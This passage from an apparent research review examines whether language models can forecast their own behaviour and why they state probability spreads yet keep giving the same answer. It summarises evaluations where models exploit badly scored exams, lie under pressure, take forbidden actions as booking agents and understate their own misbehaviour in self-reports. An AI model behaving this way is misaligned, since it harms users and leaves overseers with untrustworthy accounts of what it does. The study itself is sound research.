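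Naphade and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the reasoned verdict as its first argument, to measure how close the gut response and the forecast are to that verdict. If the probability of action A is 0.6 in the gut response, 0.7 in the forecast and 0.8 after reasoning, the divergence is 0.13 bits for the gut response and 0.04 bits for the forecast. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned verdict than gut responses were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they carry it out.

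The result shows only how well the model predicts the probabilities it later states, because the model never chooses an action. The prompts ask for the probabilities of A and B before and after the reasoning. A model that states 60% for A after reasoning might still pick A in every call if it had to decide. Sun and Zhang's shopper shows how far stated probabilities can be from choices, and GPT-5.2 could predict its later statements perfectly even if neither set of probabilities matched how often it would choose A or B.

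Forecasting may also require little knowledge of the particular dilemma. If reasoning usually moves GPT-5.2's percentages away from 50%, a forecaster could beat the gut response by moving every percentage further from 50%. The forecasting prompt also includes an instruction to focus on the model's "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", which could itself change the numbers. A control that applied the average shift to every gut response would help distinguish a general habit from forecasts specific to each dilemma.

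Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Across the benchmark's four tasks combined, models scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them (p = 0.021). The other tasks include picking out the prompt that produced a text and guessing a secret word from the model's own clues, so the combined result doesn't establish an advantage on the dilemmas. The comparison also used the average of several outside models, which is easier to beat than the best of them.

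One task in the same benchmark does check forecasts against actual answers. The model predicts, again without reasoning, a word near the start of its reply to a creative-writing prompt, such as the second or third word. The score for self-prediction was about 55%, far better than random guessing among all English words, although replies often have formulaic openings. The prompt specifies temperature 0, so a correct prediction shows that the model can anticipate its most likely wording, but not whether it knows how much its answers would vary.

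### Forecasts without probabilities

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to make simple predictions about their own output, in the form of yes-or-no answers and rankings. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only three (o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) averaged above 66.7% across three tests, where random guessing would give 50%.

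In one test, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it was given a set of candidate words and had to pick the ones it would have listed. The best model, o4-mini, was right on 63% of the candidates. Models picked far too many words, including most of those they had listed and many they had not. The SelfReflect summaries similarly included too many alternatives.

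The 50% baseline is too low for this test. Most candidates were not on the lists, so always answering no would have been right more than half the time. The best achievable score may also be below 100%, because Ezra and colleagues compared each prediction with a single list, and the list could change from one call to the next. If a word appears in 60% of a model's lists, even a perfect forecaster limited to yes or no will be wrong about it 40% of the time. Without repeated lists, they couldn't calculate a noise ceiling like the one Blandfort and Pawar used, so it's hard to say how far 63% is from that limit.

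In another test, each model predicted whether it would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about subjects such as crime. The model then received the question in a new session, and in a third session it judged whether its reply had provided an answer. o4-mini again did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. Ezra and colleagues also counted badly formatted predictions as errors, which may have lowered some scores.

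In the remaining test, each model saw four multiple-choice questions with their answers and sorted them from easiest to hardest for itself. The researchers then tested it on each question separately. They ranked questions it got right as easier than those it got wrong, and broke ties by the number of tokens it had used. On average, the models did better on this test than on the word associations but worse than on the refusals. Larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the correct order, and smaller ones about 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, even though the reasoning models were clearly better at answering the questions. A model can also do fairly well on this test by recognizing questions that most models would find hard.

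Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama 3.2 model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might pick Berlin by mistake, and then answered correctly.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Zeng and colleagues found similar failures in newer ones. They took a school arithmetic problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved correctly, with the answer 623, and added a short misleading statement. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown both versions of the problem in a separate call, each model predicted that its final answer would be the same for both. Sampling noise can't explain this error, because the edit changed the answer in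 almost every call.

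## Do these forecasts describe the model itself or AI models in general?

Suppose a model predicts that it would drop a correct answer in 30 of 100 conversations if the user objected, and a researcher runs the conversations and counts 30. The forecast is accurate, but it may contain no information specific to this model. Its training text says a great deal about AI assistants, including their habit of giving in to users, so 30% could just be a good estimate for assistants in general.

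Researchers can test whether a forecast describes the model itself by changing the subject of the question or the forecaster. If the model's forecasts are just as accurate when the question asks about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you", asking about "you" did not improve them. If a different model forecasts the behavior just as accurately, the forecast didn't require privileged access, which is information about itself that a model can use and that an equally informed outside model cannot.

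The outsider must be equally informed for the comparison to be fair, because one that has never seen the model's answers may predict them less accurately just because it lacks that information. Naphade and colleagues did not train the outsiders on the target's behavior, which may account for part of the self-advantage in their tests.

### Models trained on their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to give the outsider the same information. They collected a model's answers to short prompts and fine-tuned the model on questions about those answers. For example, one prompt was a sentence to complete, beginning "Near the summits of Mount", and the matching question was what the second character of the response would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Training used 30,000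 examples, and the tests used different datasets but the same kinds of question.

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first one.

| Model being forecast | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outside model |
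|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than another model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples probably can't either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% when it got more data. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

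After training GPT-4o to forecast its own answers, Binder and colleagues also changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about hypothetical behavior. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior, its forecasts should have matched the old answers more often.

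In the experiment closest to a comparison of distributions, Binder and colleagues compared the spread of a model's forecasts with the spread of its answers. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of its answers and "e" in 30%. The training examples contained only the letter from the model's most likely answer, so they gave no information about the 30%. On 1,000 prompts kept out of training, the researchers sampled the answers and the forecasts 20 times each at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, the mean absolute deviation between the two sets of frequencies, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after it. Training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3. These figures come from one task, predicting the second letter of the next animal in a list, and Llama improved less on other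 properties.

Each forecast in this experiment was a single letter, so the researchers repeated the forecasts to get a distribution and compared it with the distribution of the model's sampled answers. The model never wrote a percentage. Llama might have written 95% if they had asked how often the letter would be "a". The two distributions can match without the model representing the figure of 70% anywhere. If the question makes cat, bear and bat active inside the network in roughly the proportions that govern its ordinary answers, and later layers turn each animal into its second letter, the letters will come out in about the right proportions. Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, which they call self-simulation.

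Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when forecasting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a main character in their story. A network might compute one word internally before it replies, but probably not a whole review. The models also lost their advantage over outsiders when forecasting whether they would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama forecast its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, reached 76.5%.

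### A model is most similar to itself

A model can forecast its own answers better than another model can without using any information about itself. Suppose cats are common in one model's training text and dogs in another's. The first model will tend to say "cat" both when it names an animal and when it guesses what any model would name. It will therefore forecast its own answers better than the second model would forecast them, even if it treats both questions as being about animals rather than about itself.

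Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* around this objection. If only similarity matters, a near-identical model should forecast a model almost as well as that model forecasts itself. If the model has privileged access, it should have an additional advantage over the near-identical one.

They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. In one experiment they used pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical feature, and measured each model's preference between the two directly from its probabilities:

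$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored one reply over the other. They correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. The models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

A model's replies did not correlate significantly better with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, by about 0.03. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same pattern. It included random strings of words, which have no correct continuation that would lead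 all the models to the same answer.

The question's wording limits what this result shows about self-prediction. Song and colleagues asked which sentence was better English or which word was a better continuation, and a model can reasonably answer from rules of grammar instead of from its own tendencies. Using a nearly identical model as the control also makes the test demanding, because the OLMo versions had such similar direct preferences that no model had much room to show an advantage in predicting itself. The researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently.

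### Forecasting rates across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' forecasts of their own behavior with both kinds of control, answers to a question about assistants in general and forecasts by other models. Their nine evaluations include giving in to a user's objection, exploiting a badly scored exam, lying under pressure, and taking forbidden actions as an airline's booking agent. The twelve entries are six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each tested with and without reasoning. The basic question was "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" followed by the behavior. The table shows the average correlation between forecast and measured rates.

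| What the forecaster sees | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Forecast from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of their answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of their answers about themselves) |

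Self-forecasts improved with more information, but asking about "you" worked no better than the alternatives at any level of information. When the model was shown the exact items, the difference between the self and generic questions could be due to chance (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). The average rate at which other models actually showed the behavior was a much better predictor than any of these forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53.

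The 0.35 overstates how well other models do, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's item-by-item forecasts separately against every model's behavior. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own behavior and at 0.25 with that of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 might likewise have done better on the measured rates because it reads such records well. To check, the researchers had six models each read every model's record. Forecasts averaged 0.24 from a model's own record and 0.25 from another model's.

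A null result means little if all models behave alike, since there is then nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. This share was only about 0.04 for accuracy in different school subjects, because models find the same subjects hard. For the booking agent's forbidden actions it was about 0.97. There was plenty to know there, and the item-informed self-forecasts still correlated at only 0.11 with behavior. That evaluation had just seven test conditions, though, and the model saw only the opening of each long interaction, so it had to predict the user's side of the conversation too.

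One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' average behavior could predict, the item-informed self-forecasts still correlated with the remainder at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could reflect knowledge about the particular model, or a good general understanding of the items that was missing from the other models' average.

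Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones (interval −0.12 to +0.17). Item-informed forecasts reached 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones, and the frontier models' forecasts fitted the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. However, the intervals are wide, and more capable models tended to give better self-reports across all twelve entries (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), so a study with more models might find a real trend.

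### Flattering answers and answers of zero

The word "you" did change the models' forecasts. In a test with the six smaller models, 72% of the self-reports were exactly 0. This fell to 49% when Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question, from "you" to a typical AI assistant. The written reasoning suggests that the models interpret the two questions differently. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and so answers 0%, whereas the same model estimates a frequency when asked about assistants in general. A stated policy is a poor forecast if the model breaks it a third of the time.

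The self-framed answers were also more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they averaged 15 percentage points lower than the generic answers when the model saw only a description, and 9 points lower when it saw the items. On school subjects, where a high rate is good, the self-framed answers were 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the items. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is exploratory.

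Flattering here means more favorable than the generic answer, which can itself be wrong. In the badly scored exam, models understated their own rate of exploiting the scoring by only 2 points, while their generic answers were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, replacing "you" with AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it didn't make the typical answer more accurate. The average absolute error, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, went from 25 points to 27.

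Perhaps the models have accurate information about their bad behavior, but training has taught them not to report it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the respondent sees a list of behaviors and gives only the number that apply, so no single reply admits to a particular behavior. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive item gives its rate. On four evaluations, the rates recovered from the six smaller models had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior. One model gave informative answers about misusing tools when the request used slang and added that models do this all the time, but the same wording failed on the others.

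### Training on single answers and on rates

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models, and it worked again. Accuracy on held-out questions about single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. The same training barely improved the models' forecasts of rates. The average correlation for self-reports rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

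The researchers suggest that the two tasks need different information. While a network processes a prompt, it has to compute something about the response it is about to give, and it can be trained to report that. How often it gives in to users is a fact about hundreds of conversations taken together, and the network doesn't need to compute it to respond in any one of them. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't examine the inside of any model.

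Training directly on rates had a different problem, because it also changed the behavior being forecast. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". They then fine-tuned each model on its own measured rates of saying yes and tested it on new categories of question. The correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecasts of its yes-no difference and the actual difference rose from −0.17 to about 0.72, and the other three models' forecasts also improved. But the difference itself moved by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B, and the researchers conclude that the tuned Llama's forecasts partly describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

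The improvement didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations, and some of the apparent gains didn't reflect self-knowledge. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behavior, by 0.12, because fine-tuning had made Gemma more typical. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma.

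### How the two sides read each other's results

Song and colleagues attribute the success in *Looking Inward* partly to the fine-tuning and partly to the similarity between the predicting model and the model it predicts. The experiment controlled for similarity only by training both models on the same facts, and another model trained on 30,000 examples of Llama's answers still processes a new prompt in its own way. The experiment with changed behavior has the same problem, because a retrained model is still more similar to its new self than to its old one. But similarity alone can't explain the success, because the models were just as similar to themselves before training, when most of them couldn't beat the most-common-answer rule. Training must have taught them to use whatever their own processing of the prompt provides.

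Blandfort and Pawar saw something like this effect directly. They showed six models school questions and had them forecast how often named models, including themselves, would answer correctly. Forecasts correlated with behavior at 0.41 when a model forecast itself and at 0.21 when it forecast another. This difference may not reflect self-knowledge, because forecasts about other models correlated better with the forecaster's own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's. Apparently, each model worked on a question in its own way while reading it, and this affected its forecast whichever model the prompt named. These results come from the data used to tune the methods, and the effect mostly disappeared in the final test.

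If such leakage occurs, the generic question is an imperfect control. A model may answer a question about assistants in general by processing the item as it would for itself, so equal scores for "you" and "an AI agent" could mean that it used information specific to itself in both cases. The near-equal fit to other models' behavior (0.25 against 0.27) is better evidence that the forecasts are mostly generic.

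Some researchers accept the advantage but dispute whether to call it introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, grant that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they reserve introspection in the strong sense for a model that not only uses its internal states but also represents them as such. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would call forecasts of hypothetical behavior self-modeling or self-simulation. For someone who wants an accurate forecast, the name matters less than whether the model has an advantage.

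Singh and colleagues also add a control that needs no second language model. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had to predict labels computed from its own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the numerical codes for the input words did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to that activity. If this kind of classifier failed, that alone would not establish privileged access, because a more powerful outside predictor might still succeed.

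Newer work hasn't settled the disagreement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own behavior help other models predict that behavior. They helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from access to the model's own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning. Because the outside explainers all came from different families, the experiment can't show whether the advantage comes from a model's privileged access to itself or from the explainer being similar to the model it explains.

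*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the design of *Looking Inward* to test whether models can predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were both trained on 23,944 examples about one of the two, and the process was then repeated for the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Zeng and colleagues likewise warn that the gains from their training may not come from privileged access.

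A group led by Belinda Li had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, where the edit removed a hint about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the advantage is fragile, or because a model has to learn its general habits from the examples before it can benefit from private information. Learning those habits would take more data when the questions are more varied.

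## When do models state a spread but keep giving the same answer?

Instruction-tuned models do this most clearly when a prompt asks for one random draw per call. GPT-4o can write out a 70/30 target correctly, but when Jang and colleagues told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the instruction only to pick the answer with the higher percentage.

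Results were similar for other targets. One prompt specified 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o gave 1 in every call, which avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split. When asked to give each number from 1 to 5 equally often, it gave the same number in 94% of calls.

### Ten prompts for the same five targets

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five target distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven five-way split. Eight of the prompts asked for a single draw per call. One of these was a plain request, and others gave GPT-4o a description of how skewed its earlier answers had been, a warning that named the problem, 20 examples in the right proportions, or an instruction to reason in steps first. For all eight, the total variation distance from the target averaged between 0.43 and 0.52 across the five targets. A model that always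 gave one of the target's most likely answers would average 0.54, so the plain request, at 0.52, produced almost no variation.

The remaining two prompts asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, either by giving the percentages or by listing 20 answers in the right proportions. It missed the targets by an average of only 0.03.

In one of the eight failures, the prompt gave GPT-4o a correct method for drawing at random: write down a random number between 0 and 1, and answer A if it is below 0.70. GPT-4o followed the rule in every call, but its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On the two targets that gave all five possible answers a nonzero probability, its answer often didn't match the number it had written. For the even split, the two matched in only 37.5% of calls.

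The list of 20 succeeded because GPT-4o wrote the entries in nearly the same order every time, such as alternating heads and tails for the fair coin, instead of making 20 separate draws. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single entry, the model went back to giving the same answer each time.

They repeated the comparison on five other models. The table shows the average miss over the five targets for single draws, and the largest miss on any target for lists of 20.

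| Model | Single draws, average miss | Lists of 20, largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 varied its answers the most. On a 70/30 target, it gave its most common answer in 77% of calls. It still missed the five targets by much more than chance would explain. The base models that Jang and colleagues tested generally came closer to the targets than their instruction-tuned versions.

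These experiments show that a model can have the right percentages available and still not produce answers in those proportions. They don't test whether a model can predict its own answers, since it could copy the target percentages from the prompt. If the researchers had asked GPT-4o how often it would answer A, the correct reply would have been 100%, and 70% would have been wrong. They didn't ask, so the experiments don't establish whether a model would expect to miss the target.

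### Why raising the temperature doesn't help

Temperature flattens the probabilities, so it seems the obvious remedy for a model that always answers A. Whether it can work depends on the gap $g$ between the scores of the two answers. From the softmax formula, the odds of A against B at temperature $T$ are

$$\frac{P_T(A)}{P_T(B)} = e^{g/T}$$

A 70/30 split needs odds of 0.7 to 0.3, so the right temperature is

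$$T = \frac{g}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx \frac{g}{0.85}$$

When GPT-4o was told to draw between two answers 70/30, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats (units of natural logarithm) between them. Producing a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The odds in favour of A are about 2.5 million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,600 to one at temperature 2. Without the 70/30 instruction the gap was only 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture made the model's answer less variable.

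A higher limit wouldn't solve the problem, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 17, words unrelated to the question would also become likely. GPT-4o's text already broke down above 1.8 in Sun and Zhang's experiment.

No single temperature would suit every target either. For a 50/30/20 target, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75 nats, so matching the target would take a temperature of about 7. For the even split between 1 and 5, the gap was 9.21 nats. Only an infinite temperature would remove that gap, and it would also make the model produce the three forbidden numbers.

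### A one-point change in the target

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. They varied the probability in small steps and made 100 separate calls at each step. The share of "1" answers stayed near zero up to a request of 49% and jumped to nearly 100% just above 50%, instead of rising steadily with the requested probability. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to a temperature of 2 made almost no difference.

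The rule "find the larger percentage and give that answer" describes the models' behavior better than a sharpening exponent does. The exponent fits badly because it has to grow without limit as the target approaches an even split. GPT-4o's gap on the 70/30 target corresponds to an exponent of about 17. For a 49% request, even a true share of 3% for "1" would need an exponent of about 87, because 49% and 51% are so close.

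The rule overrode the models' preferences between words, which decided the answer only when the instruction gave both words the same probability. When instructed to answer "sun" 50% of the time and "moon" otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "sun" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders of the two words. At 49%, it never answered "sun", even when "sun" came first.

The pattern was less consistent when there were three possible answers. Yang and Zhang tested five models on a prompt that specified "0" half the time, "1" 40% of the time and "2" 10% of the time. The share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, so some models settled on an answer that wasn't the most likely one.

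Asking for several draws in one reply brought the overall proportions closer to the target, but the draws weren't independent. The first still followed the step, and the second tended to compensate for the first. When Yang and Zhang requested ten draws with a 15% chance of "1", most models produced exactly one "1" far too often. With independent draws, about 20% of replies would have contained no "1" and about 18% would have contained three or more.

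### What a random number from outside changes

GPT-4o's failure with the drawing procedure suggests a simple test in which the model is given a truly random number. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) ran this test on six recent models. Three were open models that run on local hardware (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

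In the simpler of two experiments, the prompt named two letters and the probability of choosing each, with nine settings from 1% to 99%. Foster varied the letters, their order and which letter had which probability, so that any bias toward one letter or position would average out. Each open model answered 480 times per probability and each commercial model 120 times, always in a new conversation. In one condition, the models could call a tool that returned only random numbers between 0 and 1, and had to work out how to use them.

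The table gives the average error across the nine probabilities, in percentage points, for models that reasoned before answering. The last column gives the error a perfect sampler would show by chance alone.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
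| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Errors of 15 to 19 points are about as large as the step rule would produce. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points. The average is that low only because the rule's error is just one point at targets of 1% and 99%. At a target of one third, the error is 33 points. The models did follow the rule. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter every time, and Luna chose it in all but 6 of 960 replies.

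With the tool, all six models were about as accurate as a perfect sampler. They requested a number in nearly every decision and turned it into the right choice. These models can evidently understand the target and carry out the drawing procedure, but they lack a source of randomness within the call.

Reasoning made the problem worse. Foster ran each open model with and without reasoning, using the same weights. Qwen's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but only 46 reasoned ones. Its immediate answers didn't match the requested probabilities either, because it tended to pick the letter whose probability the instruction gave first. It chose that letter 56% of the time even when the instruction gave it a 1% chance. Foster also tried several temperatures for the immediate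 answers, but none made any open model match the requested probabilities.

Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous choices. When the target was 50%, five of the six models came close to it, mainly because they alternated between the two letters. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so the first nine choices were enough to predict the tenth. Random draws would produce an even split in only about 12 of the 48. For unequal targets, Gemma and Qwen filled a quota for each letter in much the same way, while the other four models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time.

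### Spreads that the models work out themselves

In some tests the model has to work out the probabilities rather than copy them from the prompt. Yang and Zhang used a problem from gene sequencing, in which a laboratory reads many short fragments of genetic material and assigns each to the gene it came from. One fragment matches genes A and B equally well. So far, 1,000 fragments have matched only A and 1,500 only B, and the user wants the final totals to reflect how active the two genes are. The model should therefore assign the ambiguous fragment to A with probability 40%.

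Yang and Zhang report that all five models they tested derived the 40/60 strategy in their written reasoning, but then assigned the fragment to B in almost every call. Because the models derived the strategy themselves, this is closer to self-prediction than the experiments with given targets, although the models were describing a suitable strategy and not forecasting what they would do.

Foster found the same combination in a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Two players choose at the same time: Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more when they differ. Row's prize for Top and Left is $k$ times the base prize, and Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8.

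In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other expects the same payoff from either action. If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column expects $2-p$ base prizes from Left and $1+p$ from Right. These are equal when $p = 1/2$, whatever the value of $k$. A larger prize for Top should therefore leave Row's mixture at 50/50 and make Column play Left less often.

With $k$ at 8 and no tool, models playing Row chose Top, the action with the larger prize, in 95% to 99.7% of replies, about the same as the 96% that economists found among people in an earlier experiment. Foster read a random sample of the models' reasoning. In all 28 sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all 20 from Haiku playing Column, the model calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but continued "since I have to pick one"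 and chose Top.

Pooled results could have hidden this. In all 1,440 replies at $k = 2$, Gemma chose the action listed first. Because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts, Gemma's overall share of Top was 50%, exactly the equilibrium value.

The random-number tool helped less in the game than in the simpler task, because using it was optional. Haiku requested numbers in nearly every decision and played close to the equilibrium. Gemma requested them in 98% of decisions at $k = 2$ but only 7% at higher values of $k$, where the larger prize seemed to lead it to pick an option without the tool. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had learned a model's habits could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Against Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

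The prompt described a one-time game and didn't ask for a random choice, so a single reply of "Top" is hard to fault. Top and Bottom give Row the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. Row does worse when the opponent can predict the choice, which becomes possible once many people delegate similar decisions to the same model.

### Describing the public and playing its members

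With survey questions, the probabilities a model states come from what it knows about people. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with opinion polls on 100 questions, each with five possible answers. GPT-4o's descriptions of the public were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, while the pooled answers of its 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away.

Drawing the simulated respondents' characteristics from the people who had actually answered each question still gave a distance of 0.48, so a poor choice of respondents doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o's descriptions were more accurate than its simulated respondents even on the 25 questions it described worst, where the descriptions were off by 0.34 and the simulated respondents by 0.49.

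Jang and colleagues also measured the distance between two open models' pooled answers and each model's own description of the public. The distance was 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B's pooled answers were slightly closer to the real public (0.47) than to its own description.

The simulated respondents rarely changed their answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same question 50 times as the same person, for 100 combinations of person and question. In 57 of those combinations, all 50 answers were identical. That consistency could be reasonable for one person, but it distorts the total across respondents. Suppose 60% of every demographic group agrees with a statement. A model that gives each respondent the most likely answer for their group will produce 100% agreement, even if its estimate for every group is exactly 60%.

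Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a wider range of tasks and newer models. They built the sampled distribution from many calls about individual people, and the stated one from a single question about the population. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each distribution was from real human data, so lower is better. The table covers first moves in economic games, on a scale of 0 to 100, and answers to a personality survey, on a five-point scale.

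| Model | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Survey, sampled | Survey, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Some of the sampled scores suggest that different models kept giving the same answer. In the dictator game, where a player divides a sum of money with someone else, all nine commercial models had a distance of exactly 25.8, most likely because they all proposed the same division nearly every time.

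### Models that do better when sampled

Centaur-70B, the exception in the table, was more accurate on all nine tasks when sampled. Its developers trained it further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was 93% of the standard deviation of people's answers, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5.

The training data probably explain this, though Huang and colleagues didn't test the cause. If a model sees many people answer the same question differently and is trained to predict each answer, it does best by matching its probabilities to the share of people who gave each answer. Centaur's stated distributions in the games were also worse than any other model's, which contributes to the reversal.

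Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that models trained on human behavior tend to do better when sampled than when asked to state probabilities, but their detailed scores clearly support this only for Centaur. Of the three other such models they tested both ways, two were more accurate on five of the nine tasks when sampled, and the third on three. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, was more accurate on four when sampled, so the mixed results may have more to do with the models' small size than with their training on behavior.

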